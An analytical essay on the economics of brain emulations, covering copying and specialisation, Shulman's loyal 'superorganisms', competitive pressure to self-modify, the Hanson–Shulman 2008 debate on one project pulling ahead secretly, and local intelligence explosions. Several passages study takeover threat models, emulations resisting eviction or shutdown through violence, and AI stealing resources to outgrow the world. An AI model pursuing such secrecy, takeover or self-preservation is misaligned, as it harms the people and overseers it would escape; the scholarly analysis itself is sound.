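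Older people can still learn. The American ACTIVE trial, which began in the late 1990s, assigned 2,832 people aged 65 or over to training in memory, reasoning or mental speed, or to a group that received no training. Each course improved the ability it targeted, and the gains in reasoning and speed were still detectable ten years later. As with younger people, training in one ability did little for the others.

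These studies can't separate the effects of an ageing body from those of long experience. An emulation wouldn't suffer from narrowing arteries or dying cells unless its designers included them in the model. If these cause most of the decline, an emulation scanned at 25 could keep learning like a 25-year-old for a very long time.

Experience alone could still make emulations less able to learn. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained artificial neural networks on long series of tasks and found that standard networks gradually lost the ability to learn new ones, even though they had no cells to age. Regularly resetting a small share of their least-used units kept them learning. Brains learn differently, so this may not apply to emulations.

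Hanson's estimate that emulations would stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries goes well beyond the evidence, since nobody has had that much experience. Researchers with a working emulation could test this within weeks by running her at high speed through a subjective century, then comparing her ability to learn with that of a copy saved at the start.

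## How competition would shape specialisation

What an emulation learned first would matter a good deal if it could keep working for subjective centuries after training. The value of a course would depend on how long the emulation used it, as with a human worker, and also on how many copies the employer made afterwards, because every copy would start out with the training.

### Training one mind for many jobs

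Suppose five years of extra training would raise a contract lawyer's output by 5% for the rest of a 40-year career. She would spend five years to gain two years' worth of work, so the training would be a net loss. But if an employer trains one emulated lawyer and then makes a thousand copies, each with 40 years of work ahead, the same five years of training add 2,000 years' worth of work.

| Copies with the training | Work gained if output rises by 5% | Smallest rise in output that repays five years |
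|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 work-years | 12.5% |
| 10 | 20 work-years | 1.25% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 work-years | 0.0125% |
| 100,000 | 200,000 work-years | 0.000125% |

The careers can be short. The course repays its cost once lawyers with that training have done 100 years of work in total, which 100,000 copies could do by working two hours each.

In 1994, Hanson compared this to software, where the first copy costs a great deal and later copies cost very little. Clans might have to charge well above the running cost of their labour to recover what they spent on training. They would also have to guard the trained mind, since a thief who copied the file would get the training without paying for it. On his book's website, Hanson lists lost investments among the reasons most emulations would fear the theft of their minds.

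With a thousand copies, a 5% gain would justify 2,000 years of training, far longer than Hanson thinks a mind can go on learning. The cost of training would then hardly matter, and the main limit would be the trainee's capacity to learn, which favours narrow training. A lawyer who can learn for only 100 years could spend them all on shipping contracts or split them between shipping and patents, but she couldn't spend 100 years on each.

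Larger markets would support narrower specialists, as Adam Smith observed of human trades in 1776. Suppose a market employs 100,000 contract lawyers, the work divides into 100 fields, and five years spent on one field raises a lawyer's output there by 5%. Human lawyers would need a total of 500,000 years of training to gain the equivalent of 200,000 years of work. Emulations would need only 500 years, because one trainee per field could be copied. If the market then doubled, the trade could split every field in two without increasing the training per lawyer.

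### A few clans in most jobs

All these specialists could still come from very few originals. One clan could train one copy in shipping contracts and another in patents, then make many copies of each. Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations would also enter trades where none of them had experience, as long as the wage covered the cost of training and someone would lend them the money for it.

Today a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on law. If she could copy herself for the price of the hardware, her copies could do both jobs. The secretary would keep his job only if he typed more per unit of running cost than her copies did.

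At subsistence wages, a small advantage would be enough for one clan of emulations to take over a whole occupation. If every emulation costs 1 unit an hour to run and a new clan does 5% more work in that hour, competition will push down the price of the work until the old clan's copies earn about 0.95 units an hour, which is too little to pay for their hardware.

In his 1994 article, Hanson suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs. This could happen if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing emulation, or if hardware was already so cheap that the first emulations could run very fast. They would then have a proven record and more experience than later arrivals. But at the LessWrong memo's estimate of $40,000 an hour, early hardware would be expensive. The first emulations' head start in experience would also matter less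 once they became set in their ways. The 1,000 clans of *The Age of Em* seem more plausible than a few dozen, though both numbers are guesses.

Such concentration would make it hard to say who was rich. Hanson and Hughes (2007) debated this by email in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*, after the bioethicist James Hughes argued for taxing the rich to support the poor. Hanson replied that a heavily copied clan would be poor if measured by income per copy but rich if counted as a single person. He leaned towards treating copies separately, because he expected them to diverge quickly. Hughes found the problem troubling, and wondered whether a legislature might need one chamber to represent personalities and another to represent bodies.

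### What would keep workers broad and varied

Specialists have to pass work to each other. Suppose a contract takes a general lawyer ten hours, and ten specialists could each do their part 5% more productively. Together they would save just under half an hour. But if each of the nine handovers took the receiving lawyer five minutes, that would add 45 minutes, not counting the time of the lawyer explaining the work. Cheaper training wouldn't help, because the loss recurs with every contract.

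Copying whole teams would reduce this cost. Ten lawyers who had worked together for years would need less explanation, and every copy of the team would start with their shared habits. Hanson says on the book's website that he expects emulations usually to copy in teams. But a team is harder to adapt than a single worker, because replacing one member loses some of the practice the others have had with her.

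Specialists are also at a disadvantage because memories are hard to merge. If one copy has spent five years on tax law and another five years on patents, a client who needs both has to hire both copies, or someone has to train a third copy for ten years. Firms would therefore keep some generalists for problems that span several fields, even if specialists did most of the routine work.

Employers would also have reasons to hire from more than one clan. Suppose a lawyer has a 10% chance of overlooking a flaw in a contract. If two lawyers from different clans check it and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the flaw is 1%. If two copies of the same lawyer check it, with the same blind spots, the chance may stay close to 10%.

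In research, a thousand copies of the best chemist might all have the same idea. Hanson accepted in 1994 that a large family of copies would be at a disadvantage in trades that reward creativity, though he thought standardised workers might do better in contract law because they could share a reputation. He also expected members of a million-copy family to try hard to be different. Different training would help them, but they would all have started with the same brain.

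### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are much more tightly bound than ordinary clans because their members will sacrifice themselves for the group.

Short-lived copies of a worker at her best would, on this argument, produce extra output. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape when its task was done, but a member of a superorganism would accept being replaced by another member. This willingness would also make it easier to run experiments that test many copies and end most of them.

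Shared values would make members loyal to their group. All copies made from one saved state begin with the same motives, so the group could test that state thoroughly and then trust every copy. Experience might later change a copy's values, but members could agree to be shut down before that happened.

Shared values would also help a group limit its numbers, because members who all cared about the group's profits would hold back from making too many copies without needing a court to stop them. In the earlier example of the contract lawyers, a clan with a monopoly would earn most by stopping at 25,000 copies. Each would earn 2 units an hour and cost 1 to run, leaving 25,000 units an hour for research or other projects. At 100,000 copies nothing would be left. But each copy would be tempted to make another, because it could keep the extra unit while the resulting fall in wages cost each of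 the others almost nothing. Patents and copyright might restrain them, but Shulman expects enforcement to be difficult, since labour makes up so much of business costs that the rewards for piracy would be enormous.

Shulman thinks some people already have suitable views. In a 2009 survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought she dies. Other people might accept their own death for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if copies remained to carry on their lives. Even an emulation who cared only about her future selves would have a reason to encourage loyalty among them. If she is about to become two copies and cares equally about both, she will want them to care equally about each other.

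Once a few such groups existed in an economy with subsistence wages, a modest productivity advantage would let them outbid other emulations for hardware until they made up most of the population. A government could forbid this within its borders, but its economy might then fall behind those of countries that allowed it.

War could give superorganisms a further advantage. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. That would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but no worse for a superorganism than the daily replacement of copies, provided it could rebuild its hardware. Recovering from a 90% loss takes a little over three doublings, or about three months if the economy doubled monthly and more than three years if it doubled yearly. The slower recovery would give a third power plenty of time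 to take advantage.

Shulman also sees uses for superorganisms in government. Billions of copies of one tested emulation could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with fresh copies replacing old ones before their loyalties changed. They could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent dictatorship. Rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint teams of inspectors. The teams could be limited to short, public messages, and regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would keep them from carrying secrets home. On a large enough scale, such teams could produce what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level.

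### Hanson's case for contracts

In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that property, contracts and trade already give people easier ways to secure most of these gains. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including what resources the copy would start with and that it would end when it could no longer support itself financially. Competition would favour people who accepted such terms peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a group.

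Sharing values within a clan wouldn't remove the need for property rights either. Members would still need protection from other clans, which might steal from them or enslave them. Hanson argues that once a legal system existed for that purpose, applying it among copies of the same person would take little extra effort.

He also doubts that copies of one saved mind could fill every kind of job. Suppose a generalist can do 90 units of work a day in each of three jobs, while a specialist does 100 in her own job and 70 in the other two. The generalist has the better average, 90 against 80, but an employer who gives each job to the right specialist gets 100 in all three. A superorganism that used only the generalist would be 10% less productive, and it could not survive that disadvantage when everyone works near subsistence.

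Using many trained minds would solve that problem but make shared values harder to maintain. Hanson reads Shulman's argument as treating values like a small file that every part of a large system could carry. He thinks values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind, so copies that adapt to different work would come to want different things. Finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. He points out that brains have more unified values than families do, and firms more than nations. Evolution and culture have also long shaped people to be loyal to teams, so increasing loyalty further might reduce something else, such as mental agility.

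Hanson accepts that copies of one intensely trained worker might fill a whole range of jobs, and that they would coordinate slightly better because they have similar values. But he sees no reason for this to spread to a whole civilisation.

How far each of them is right depends partly on how much a worker needs to remember. In a comment on Econlib (2016), Hanson notes that workers in many jobs learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. A firm could restart a clerk who answers single questions from the same state every two hours, but a lawyer restarted midway through a year-long negotiation would forget what the other side had said. Resetting copies therefore works best in jobs that leave little time for values to change anyway. Guards and inspectors may be important exceptions, because their shifts are short and their loyalty matters a great deal.

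The effort of checking values also matters, though perhaps less than Hanson suggests. A group has to test each trained mind only once before copying it, so the effort is spread over thousands of workers, as it is with training. If a hundred specialists each needed a year of tests, that would add 100 years of work in a trade that employed 100,000 people. Testing would be a serious obstacle if copies had to live long enough for their values to drift, or if nobody could design a reliable test.

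Courts may matter most. Copies could limit their numbers by contract if courts enforced the limit. An employer who controlled the hardware could end a copy that changed its mind, though the copy might do poor work in its last hour. If courts were weak and piracy common, loyalty would be worth much more, because a loyal copy might refuse to work for whoever stole it.

Competition also limits the profit from restraint. If rival lawyers will work at cost, a clan that is 5% more productive can charge only about 5% more per copy. In the example, that premium would bring in about 4,800 units an hour across the whole trade instead of 25,000. It would still repay five years of training, or 10,000 units, in just over two hours.

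For these reasons, Hanson's argument about markets is stronger than Shulman's. Groups as large as a trade seem likely, and ordinary contracts could hold most of them together. Shulman's case for larger groups rests on war and treaties, where no court has authority over the parties. Hanson's reply doesn't address the treaty teams, and property rights offer little help between powers that could destroy each other.

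### Outsourcing parts of a mind

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines specialisation extending to parts of the mind. In his scenario, scientists gradually learn to isolate a module, a part of the brain that does one kind of thinking, and connect it to modules from other emulations. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they work together more easily, and some modules specialise in translating between standards.

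Emulations would then begin to rent modules for mental work they used to do themselves. One might rent an arithmetic module for her accounts, then a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to manage her assets and make decisions about her life. An emulation who kept all these abilities might enjoy using them, as some people enjoy growing their own vegetables, but more efficient competitors would gradually replace her.

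Bostrom fears that the result would be a rich and complex society with no conscious beings to benefit from it. A network of modules might resemble a company, which can own property and pursue goals, though people don't usually think it has feelings of its own.

He doesn't claim this will happen. He allows that the most efficient arrangement might be a bundle of abilities about as large as a human mind, if a mathematics module worked well only with the language and executive modules that developed alongside it. But he sees no strong reason to count on that, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

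In a second scenario, workers remain conscious but have no time for anything except repetitive work. Humour, art and friendship survived among humans partly because they show others something about a person's abilities. Bostrom doubts that emulations would keep them for this reason, since emulations don't need to attract mates and could hire an auditor to verify their skills. It is less clear whether the workers would be unhappy. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, lists the absence of injury and selection for people who like work among the relevant considerations.

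Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep the qualities people value. In his debate with Hanson, Hughes similarly proposed a law reserving at least 30% of each emulation's computing for its own enrichment. But Bostrom argues that only a singleton could maintain such a policy for long, because less scrupulous rivals would outgrow any one country that adopted it.

*Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists people's inability to outsource their thinking among the limits that have protected human nature so far. People already outsource arithmetic to calculators without becoming less human, but the danger begins when they also outsource the choice of their goals.

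That limit would probably hold for early emulations. Replacing a person's language module with someone else's would require a structural redesign rather than a tweak. The overhead of handovers also applies inside a mind, where parts may exchange signals many times a second. Hanson wrote in 1994 that people might eventually learn to split off parts of minds, but that the era of emulations would then be over.

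### Would employers keep the whole person?

Employers might be able to make minds less human without taking them apart. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (2016), argues that Hanson's emulations are too much like people today. He imagines an electric-car battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with an algorithm and its chief executive with software. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders, and its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies. Each step raises profits, but the company ends up serving no human purpose. Alexander borrows the idea from the writer Nick Land and calls the result the "Ascended Economy".

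Alexander sees Hanson's world as an early stage of this process. Emulations have already lost their biological bodies and the ability to have children in the usual way. Employers might next remove their leisure, reduce their interest in sex and apply the equivalent of a stimulant to selected parts of the brain, with a larger dose for workers whose thoughts wandered. Employers might also control the part of the brain that produces feelings of reward, which he considers worse than slavery. Even if most people were horrified, employers would need to copy only the few who agreed.

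Caplan reaches a similar conclusion based on selection for docile workers. One reader of his review suggested going further and removing self-awareness while keeping intelligence. Hanson answered that nobody knows of a part of the brain responsible for self-awareness that could be removed while leaving the rest working.

In his exchange with Caplan on Econlib, Hanson modelled emulated workers on the few hundred most productive people alive today. He argued that threats of pain don't motivate such people and seem useful only for routine physical labour. Caplan replied that these people are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't and built a bomb quickly while fearing for their lives. He added that employers would know exactly how much an emulation could do, so they could punish poor work without punishing emulations that were already doing their best. But the bomb project's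 success doesn't show that fear caused it, and creative work is hard to judge even when the worker is a copy of someone familiar.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson argues that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. The mind's existing parts helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and adapt them than to discard most of them. Workers whose minds wander may notice problems or opportunities that more focused workers would miss. Workers who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who also build relationships, which love and sex can help to maintain. Hanson adds that Alexander, who writes long essays on top of a demanding job, is the kind of person employers would want to copy with few changes.

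The stimulant trial in which volunteers worked longer but chose less efficiently gives Hanson some support. More precise tweaks might avoid that effect, but the result suggests that concentration is not the same as good work.

His point about breaks is weaker. He says that breaks raise productivity whether or not workers are well motivated. That may be true of people who have to keep working when they are tired, but an employer of emulations could replace a tired worker. Alexander's example is a surgeon who sleeps well one night and whose state is saved the next morning. Each copy operates until it tires, then ends, and a fresh copy takes the next patient. These copies would still have human minds, but they would experience little except work.

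Whole minds are most likely to remain useful in work that requires judgement, trust and years of accumulated knowledge, at least until engineers understand brains well enough to rebuild them. Hanson limits this claim to the early era.

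## Whether competition speeds up self-modification or spreads it

Even if employers kept most emulated minds recognisably human, they would have a reason to keep adjusting them, because a clan that worked slightly better could take over a trade. Competition might therefore make minds change faster. It might also let one group get far ahead of its rivals, but minds could change quickly without that happening, for example if every clan adopted each useful tweak within a week. A laboratory that improved its emulations in secret might also get far ahead while most other minds hardly changed.

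### Why a clan might accept a dangerous change

Shulman argues that competition near subsistence would push emulations to modify themselves in ways they would rather avoid. Suppose a tweak raises output by 5% but carries some risk of insanity or a change in values. Once rivals adopt it, even a clan that dislikes the risk must adopt the tweak too or be priced out. Shulman fears that after many such rounds the population could consist of minds that earlier generations would have thought worthless.

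This argument is much stronger for some risks than for others. Suppose the tweak drives 2% of copies mad each year, and employers take a month to notice each case and restore the worker from a backup. The employers would lose less than 0.2% of their output, so the tweak would still be well worth having. If it drove half the copies mad every week, clans that used it would lose business. Competition removes changes that reduce output on balance, but not a change that makes a clan less honest with strangers or less fond of its friends without affecting its output. If each tweak has a 1% chance of such an effect, a clan that accepts 100 tweaks has a 63% chance of at least one.

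A cautious clan might also survive longer than the argument suggests. With savings worth one month's running costs, it could cover a 5% shortfall for 20 months. In that time it could watch what happened to rivals that adopted the tweak, then adopt it too if it proved safe. But it couldn't expand while it waited, and in an economy that doubled every month, its rivals could grow a million-fold before its savings ran out.

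### What slows the race

Employers would have reasons to leave working minds alone. An emulated lawyer's training, software and colleagues all suit her current mind, and a tweak that improves her reasoning might disturb what she has learned. Suppose a tweak adds 1% to output but requires a new trainee to repeat 30 years of training. In a clan of 100,000 lawyers, the extra output makes up for the training time in 11 days, but in a clan of 100 it takes 30 years. Retraining would therefore do little to slow change in large trades, but small specialisms could keep using old minds for a long time.

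Customers and suppliers are harder to retrain. Hanson (2008), in *Emulations Go Foom*, expected that even after emulations became cheaper than human workers, it might take months or years to get regulatory approval, learn how to sell them, and persuade people to reorganise their work around them. Later changes to the same emulations would probably meet less resistance, though some of these delays would recur if a change made familiar workers behave differently.

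Buyers might also prefer workers with a long record. Suppose an altered surgeon does 2% more operations but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a failure that costs as much as 50 years of her work. The expected loss is 5% of her output, so a hospital that has to pay for the damage would keep the older version. Running 1,000 times faster than a human, she could complete five years of simulated surgery in under two days, but building a record with real patients would take much longer. Buyers have this reason for caution only if they bear the cost of failure. A firm that sold an altered fraudster's services might profit even though her victims lost money.

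Copying without payment slows invention but helps inventions spread faster. A clan of 5,000 programmers would need a year of exclusive use of a 1% tweak to recover the cost of the trial described earlier, while a clan of 100,000 would need only 18 days. If rivals could steal the tweak within a month, the large clan would still run the trial, but the small one would do better to wait and copy the result.

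Rivals would gain little by stealing a tweak that worked only on the mind researchers had tested it on. Shulman points out that the more improvements are of this kind, the more they favour a tightly bound group that can keep experimenting on its own members.

### The exchange of 2008

In a series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008, Hanson and Shulman debated whether one emulation project could pull far ahead. They used the slang term "foom" for a sudden, runaway increase in ability.

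Hanson argued that no group of investors could be persuaded to pay a trillion dollars for an attempt at brain emulation with a 1% chance of success, though the attempt may be worth making for society. Once the cost fell below a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try and most to fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and enormous investment would follow. Hanson couldn't think of many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected the leader to be no more than about a year ahead.

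The leading project would then try to make its emulation cheaper by simplifying the code, while checking that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected gains of several orders of magnitude to come easily at first and then become hard to find. A few insights would bring large savings, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements. Once an emulation cost much less than the wages of some profession, some project would start selling the emulation's services despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. The first project to sell emulations might not be the first to make them really cheap.

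Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. He pointed out that the project could scan its own engineers. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project no longer has to recruit experts and teach them how its software works. It can run one engineer at high speed while she learns what she needs to know, then copy her as many times as its hardware allows. The copies improve the emulation code, which lets the same hardware run more copies that can improve the code further.

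He described this process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years the project has spent on the design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing it has, which stays fixed in the short run. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it depends on *s*. Knowledge then grows at the rate:

d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

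This works like the earlier equation for returns to improvement, with knowledge in place of ability. Growth is exponential only if efficiency rises in exact proportion to knowledge.

Shulman wrote that ten times as much hardware would bring an "immediate explosion" in software, which overstates what his equation implies. If *h* is ten times as large, everything happens ten times as fast, but returns still diminish. In a race, though, the extra speed may be enough. The table shows how much more efficient a project's code becomes in the year after its first useful emulation, assuming the project employed 3,000 people for the ten years before.

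| Rise in efficiency for each doubling of knowledge | 3,000 human engineers | 100,000 emulated engineers at the start | 10 million emulated engineers at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1% | 17% | 89% |
| 23% | 3% | 68% | 10-fold |
| 41% | 5% | 2.7-fold | 170-fold |

All three rows have diminishing returns, yet with enough hardware a one-year lead could still be worth a factor of ten or more.

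The lead would shrink once a rival had working emulations too. In the bottom right case, if the rival starts a year after the leader with the same hardware, the leader's code is 170 times as efficient as the rival's on that day. After another year it is only twice as efficient, because the rival quickly makes the same easy gains. The gap would last only if each doubling of knowledge at least doubled efficiency. In the other cases, the leader has a large advantage for months, and the outcome depends on how it uses that time.

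### Where Hanson and Shulman part

Hanson granted that emulated engineers could improve emulations, but he denied that having cheap ones gives their owner an advantage in research. In the comments under Shulman's post, he based this on opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by using something. If an emulated engineer costs $50 an hour to run and customers will pay $200 an hour for her work, the project gives up $200 an hour by using her for its own research, which is the same amount a rival would pay to hire her. The project has become rich, but any rival that can raise money can buy the same research.

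This is correct once anyone can hire the engineer. Shulman was describing the period before that, when the project has told no one and its rivals still have to hire humans, so it gets far more research for its money than they do. He also thought the owners would gain by waiting to sell emulations, because sales would probably leak the design and turn a monopoly into a competitive market. Yudkowsky, who sided with Shulman, added that many software companies sell services without releasing their source code.

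Hanson expected the project to start selling promptly once it could, while Shulman expected it to keep its engineers for itself until it was far ahead. Hanson thought information would leak anyway. Shulman answered that firms often keep technical secrets for months, and that the American atomic bomb project kept its secrets from Nazi Germany better than from the Soviet Union because some of its scientists were communists. A project staffed by copies of a few loyal people might leak less than any previous project. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since even twins fight.

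Hardware is a bigger problem for Shulman's account than secrecy. He assumed that once an emulation cost less than a well-paid human, a government could run many millions of them on its country's data centres. But an emulation can meet that condition and still be expensive. At $200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 10 million engineers would need $4 trillion of computing a year. The 100,000 engineers in the table's middle column would need $40 billion a year, which is more plausible for a national project.

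A private project would find even that difficult. Shulman suggested that it could sell music, books and computer games through an existing company without revealing who had made them, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had spare computing power. These methods might pay for thousands of engineers, but raising $40 billion a year in secret is hard to imagine. He also considered it absurd that a government would leave such a firm alone, and expected any government that found out to seize the technology under national security laws. A large lead is therefore most plausible for a state, which doesn't need the revenue that Hanson thought nobody could resist.

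The equation also treats all researcher-years as equal. Ten million engineers would do about 27,000 researcher-years of work in one day, nearly as much as the original team did in ten years, but nobody would expect that day's work to replace a decade of research. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), an account of a talk he gave with Shulman, Sandberg makes the same point about AI, saying that 10,000 people working for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people working for ten. Emulations could partly avoid this problem by running faster. Ten thousand engineers at a speed-up of 1,000 would do as much work as ten million at human speed, and could fit a decade of consecutive research into less than four days. This would require hardware that could run them that fast and experiments that consisted entirely of software.

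### What happens to clans that fall behind

The next day, in *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman argued that Hanson's competitive economy could not remain peaceful. He imagined a data centre with millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, all specialists in one programming language. When a new language replaces it, copies of another programmer, Bob, offer to do the work for less. The Alices can no longer pay their rent and know the owner will soon shut them down. Shulman asked whether they would accept this or use politics and violence to take the owners' wealth. They would have many potential allies, because most other clans could expect the same fate.

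He concluded that Hanson faced a dilemma. If emulations aren't obedient enough to accept eviction, their numbers and skills will let them take the property of human investors. If they are that obedient, one government could use a population of them to take over the world.

Outcomes between these two are possible. A person can accept a court's ruling against her without being willing to conquer other countries for her landlord. Evicted emulations could also be slowed down instead of deleted. If the cost of running an emulation falls in proportion to its speed, a million retired Alices running at a thousandth of human speed would cost as much as a thousand working at human speed. Their employer could promise them this retirement before making the copies, much as firms promise pensions. But somebody would have to honour that promise for as long as the retirees lived, and competition would favour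 clans that agreed to work without it.

Shulman's scenario also suggests a limit on the pace of change. The faster clans improve, the more often they replace one another, and the more emulations stand to gain from a ban on further tweaks. If most emulations expected to lose their jobs to the next round, they might vote for a ban.

### Fifteen arguments against a local explosion

*The Age of Em* considers a more extreme possibility, which Hanson calls a local intelligence explosion. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, a small team with one AI system starts with tiny resources by world standards. The team finds a major innovation in the system's architecture, which quickly leads to several related ones. The system becomes better than the rest of the world put together at stealing resources or making itself smarter. It then outgrows the rest of the world economy and takes over, all within days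 to months. For emulations, the equivalent would be a small project that redesigned one emulated mind.

Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt this scenario. They fall into four groups.

| Subject | Hanson's arguments | Force against an explosion among emulations |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Architecture has mattered only modestly in 60 years; new architectures are increasingly rare; better algorithms seem to follow better hardware | Weak, since an emulation takes its architecture from a brain |
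| Human origins | Human and other primate brains differ only modestly; the difference at first sped up innovation without directly improving performance; humans won mainly by sharing culture | Moderate, but one clan could be large enough to have a culture of its own |
| How minds work | Detail matters more than architecture; humans are bad at tasks their ancestors didn't need; many biases are useful; each task uses many modules; very smart AI would still have biases | Strong against smarter minds, weaker against cheaper ones |
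| How research works | Research isn't vastly underfunded; most economic progress doesn't come from basic research; most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses; intelligence isn't vastly more useful in research than elsewhere | Moderate, because emulations would change the supply of researchers |

The strongest argument against a sudden takeoff is that minds have many parts. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), Hanson gives this as his main reason for doubting that one will happen. If a task spends equal time in 20 brain modules, doubling the speed of one module saves only 2.5% of the total time. A team would need many separate discoveries to make a mind much better at everything, and its rivals would probably make some of them first. Open Philanthropy replied that a few insights might produce a system that could quickly learn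 how to improve itself in many areas. Such a system could become very complicated even though its makers had discovered only a few learning methods.

The argument from many modules is weaker against the possibility of making emulations cheaper. Different parts of the brain do different jobs, but all of them contain synapses, and the same code might model most of those synapses. One insight into modeling synapses could therefore make the whole emulation cheaper. Hanson's own forecast of large early savings implies that such insights exist.

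Yudkowsky objected in the 2008 discussion that nobody could make emulations a thousand times more efficient without understanding them well enough to improve their intelligence too. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably model far more detail than necessary. This is a good answer as long as the efficiency gains come from leaving out that detail, which requires no theory of how the brain thinks.

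Hanson's point about geniuses is also weaker for emulations. Geniuses don't produce most research, partly because there are so few of them. A project could copy its best emulated researcher 100,000 times. The copies might often have the same ideas, but much of the work on emulation code would consist of testing small changes, which depends less on original ideas.

Hanson's remaining defence is that other groups can copy an innovation or trade with whoever has it. In the interview, he cited Google, whose software advances gave it a big advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. Europeans led the world in innovation during the Industrial Revolution, but they needed to trade with other regions, and their inventions spread. Hanson thinks an AI could take over only if it didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone.

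An emulation project would need other people's chips and electricity. Better code could multiply its workers within months, but machinery would still limit how fast it could build a power station. A small team would therefore have to buy, rent or steal nearly everything else it needed, which makes Hanson's scenario unlikely. The fifteen arguments are weaker against Shulman's government project, which starts with an army and a large share of the world's computing.

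In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson writes that innovations are "typically tiny compared to the world economy". But emulation would be a huge exception, since he expects it to cut the economy's doubling time from years to weeks. We can therefore infer little about who would control it from the many small innovations of the past.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a chance of about 60% that AI systems improving their own software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. The forecast covers AI, not emulations, and only the overall speed of progress, so it doesn't show that one group would take over. But when progress is faster, a lead of the same length matters more. If three years of progress took one year, a project four months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by a year of progress at the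 old pace.

### Which technology comes last

Emulation requires scanning, computer hardware and models of brain cells, and how quickly the transition happens depends partly on which is ready last. If hardware is last, the first emulation appears as soon as somebody can afford to run one. At that point there is no spare computing power to run thousands more, so their number can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper or the code improves.

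The economist James Miller described such a beginning in *Billion Dollar Bots*, another post from the 2008 exchange. A group with $300 million rents perhaps $3 billion worth of computing hardware for 1,000 off-peak hours. Its emulation thinks at a tenth of human speed. It is useless as a worker, but everyone can see that cheaper ones will follow. Governments and investors then have years to prepare, though Miller expected them to spend trillions of dollars trying to build them first.

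If scanning or modelling is the last technology emulation needs, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers are stuck. When they succeed, there is a hardware overhang, meaning that far more computing power exists than the first emulations need, so their owners can immediately run many of them or run them very fast. Sandberg and Shulman made this argument, mainly about AI, in *Why early singularities are softer*. They concluded that people who expect software to be difficult should expect a late and sudden change, and that it is hard to argue consistently for a late but smooth one. Sandberg added that the same would apply to emulations if neuroscience delayed them.

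The table shows how much waiting could matter. It starts from the $40,000 an hour in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* and assumes that computing prices keep halving every two and a half years.

| Year of the first working emulation | Cost of running it for an hour | Emulations that $1 billion a year could run continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $40,000 | 3 |
| 2048 | $90 | 1,300 |
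| 2068 | 35 cents | 330,000 |

The middle date is close to Schons's optimistic one. By then emulations would be just cheap enough for senior jobs, with little overhang. If they arrived another 20 years later, the first successful project could start with as many emulations as a city has people. Prices may not fall so steadily for four decades, but according to the survey of brain emulation research, missing data is already a bigger obstacle than hardware, so a late and sudden arrival is a real possibility.

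The amount of warning people get would probably depend on whether scanning or modelling came last, a point the reading guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* credits to Bostrom. If scanning came last, outsiders could watch researchers move from flies to mice to monkeys. If modelling came last, scanned human brains might sit in storage for years until someone, perhaps quite suddenly, worked out how to run them.

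An overhang of cheap hardware would make the overall change faster, but it would help one group pull ahead only if that group could keep its secrets. If an emulation costs thousands of dollars an hour to run, only rich organisations can use one, even if the file leaks, whereas at 35 cents an hour anyone who steals the file can start a firm.

### Regulation, monopoly and delay

Slow, careful testing is the obvious way to improve minds without damaging their values, but it works only if everyone who can alter emulations agrees to it. Otherwise, one careless project could outgrow all the careful ones. This risk is the main argument for strictly regulating emulation or giving a single organisation control over it.

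Miller compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma between the American and Chinese militaries. Both would prefer that everyone go slowly and safely, but each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. He hoped the United States would lead by so much that China wouldn't try to race, but doubted this would happen. Hanson objected that such races begin because people assume they are in a total war. He saw emulation as another cost-saving technology that firms and countries would adopt because it paid.

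Shulman would prefer rivals to coordinate. In 2008 he called for open development and treaties backed by inspection, and by 2010 he thought that emulations might want a singleton to escape unrestrained competition. He also recommended choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, since their values might shape what came later. But a singleton powerful enough to prevent reckless self-modification could also do many other things, and it would be hard to remove if its values were bad or began to drift.

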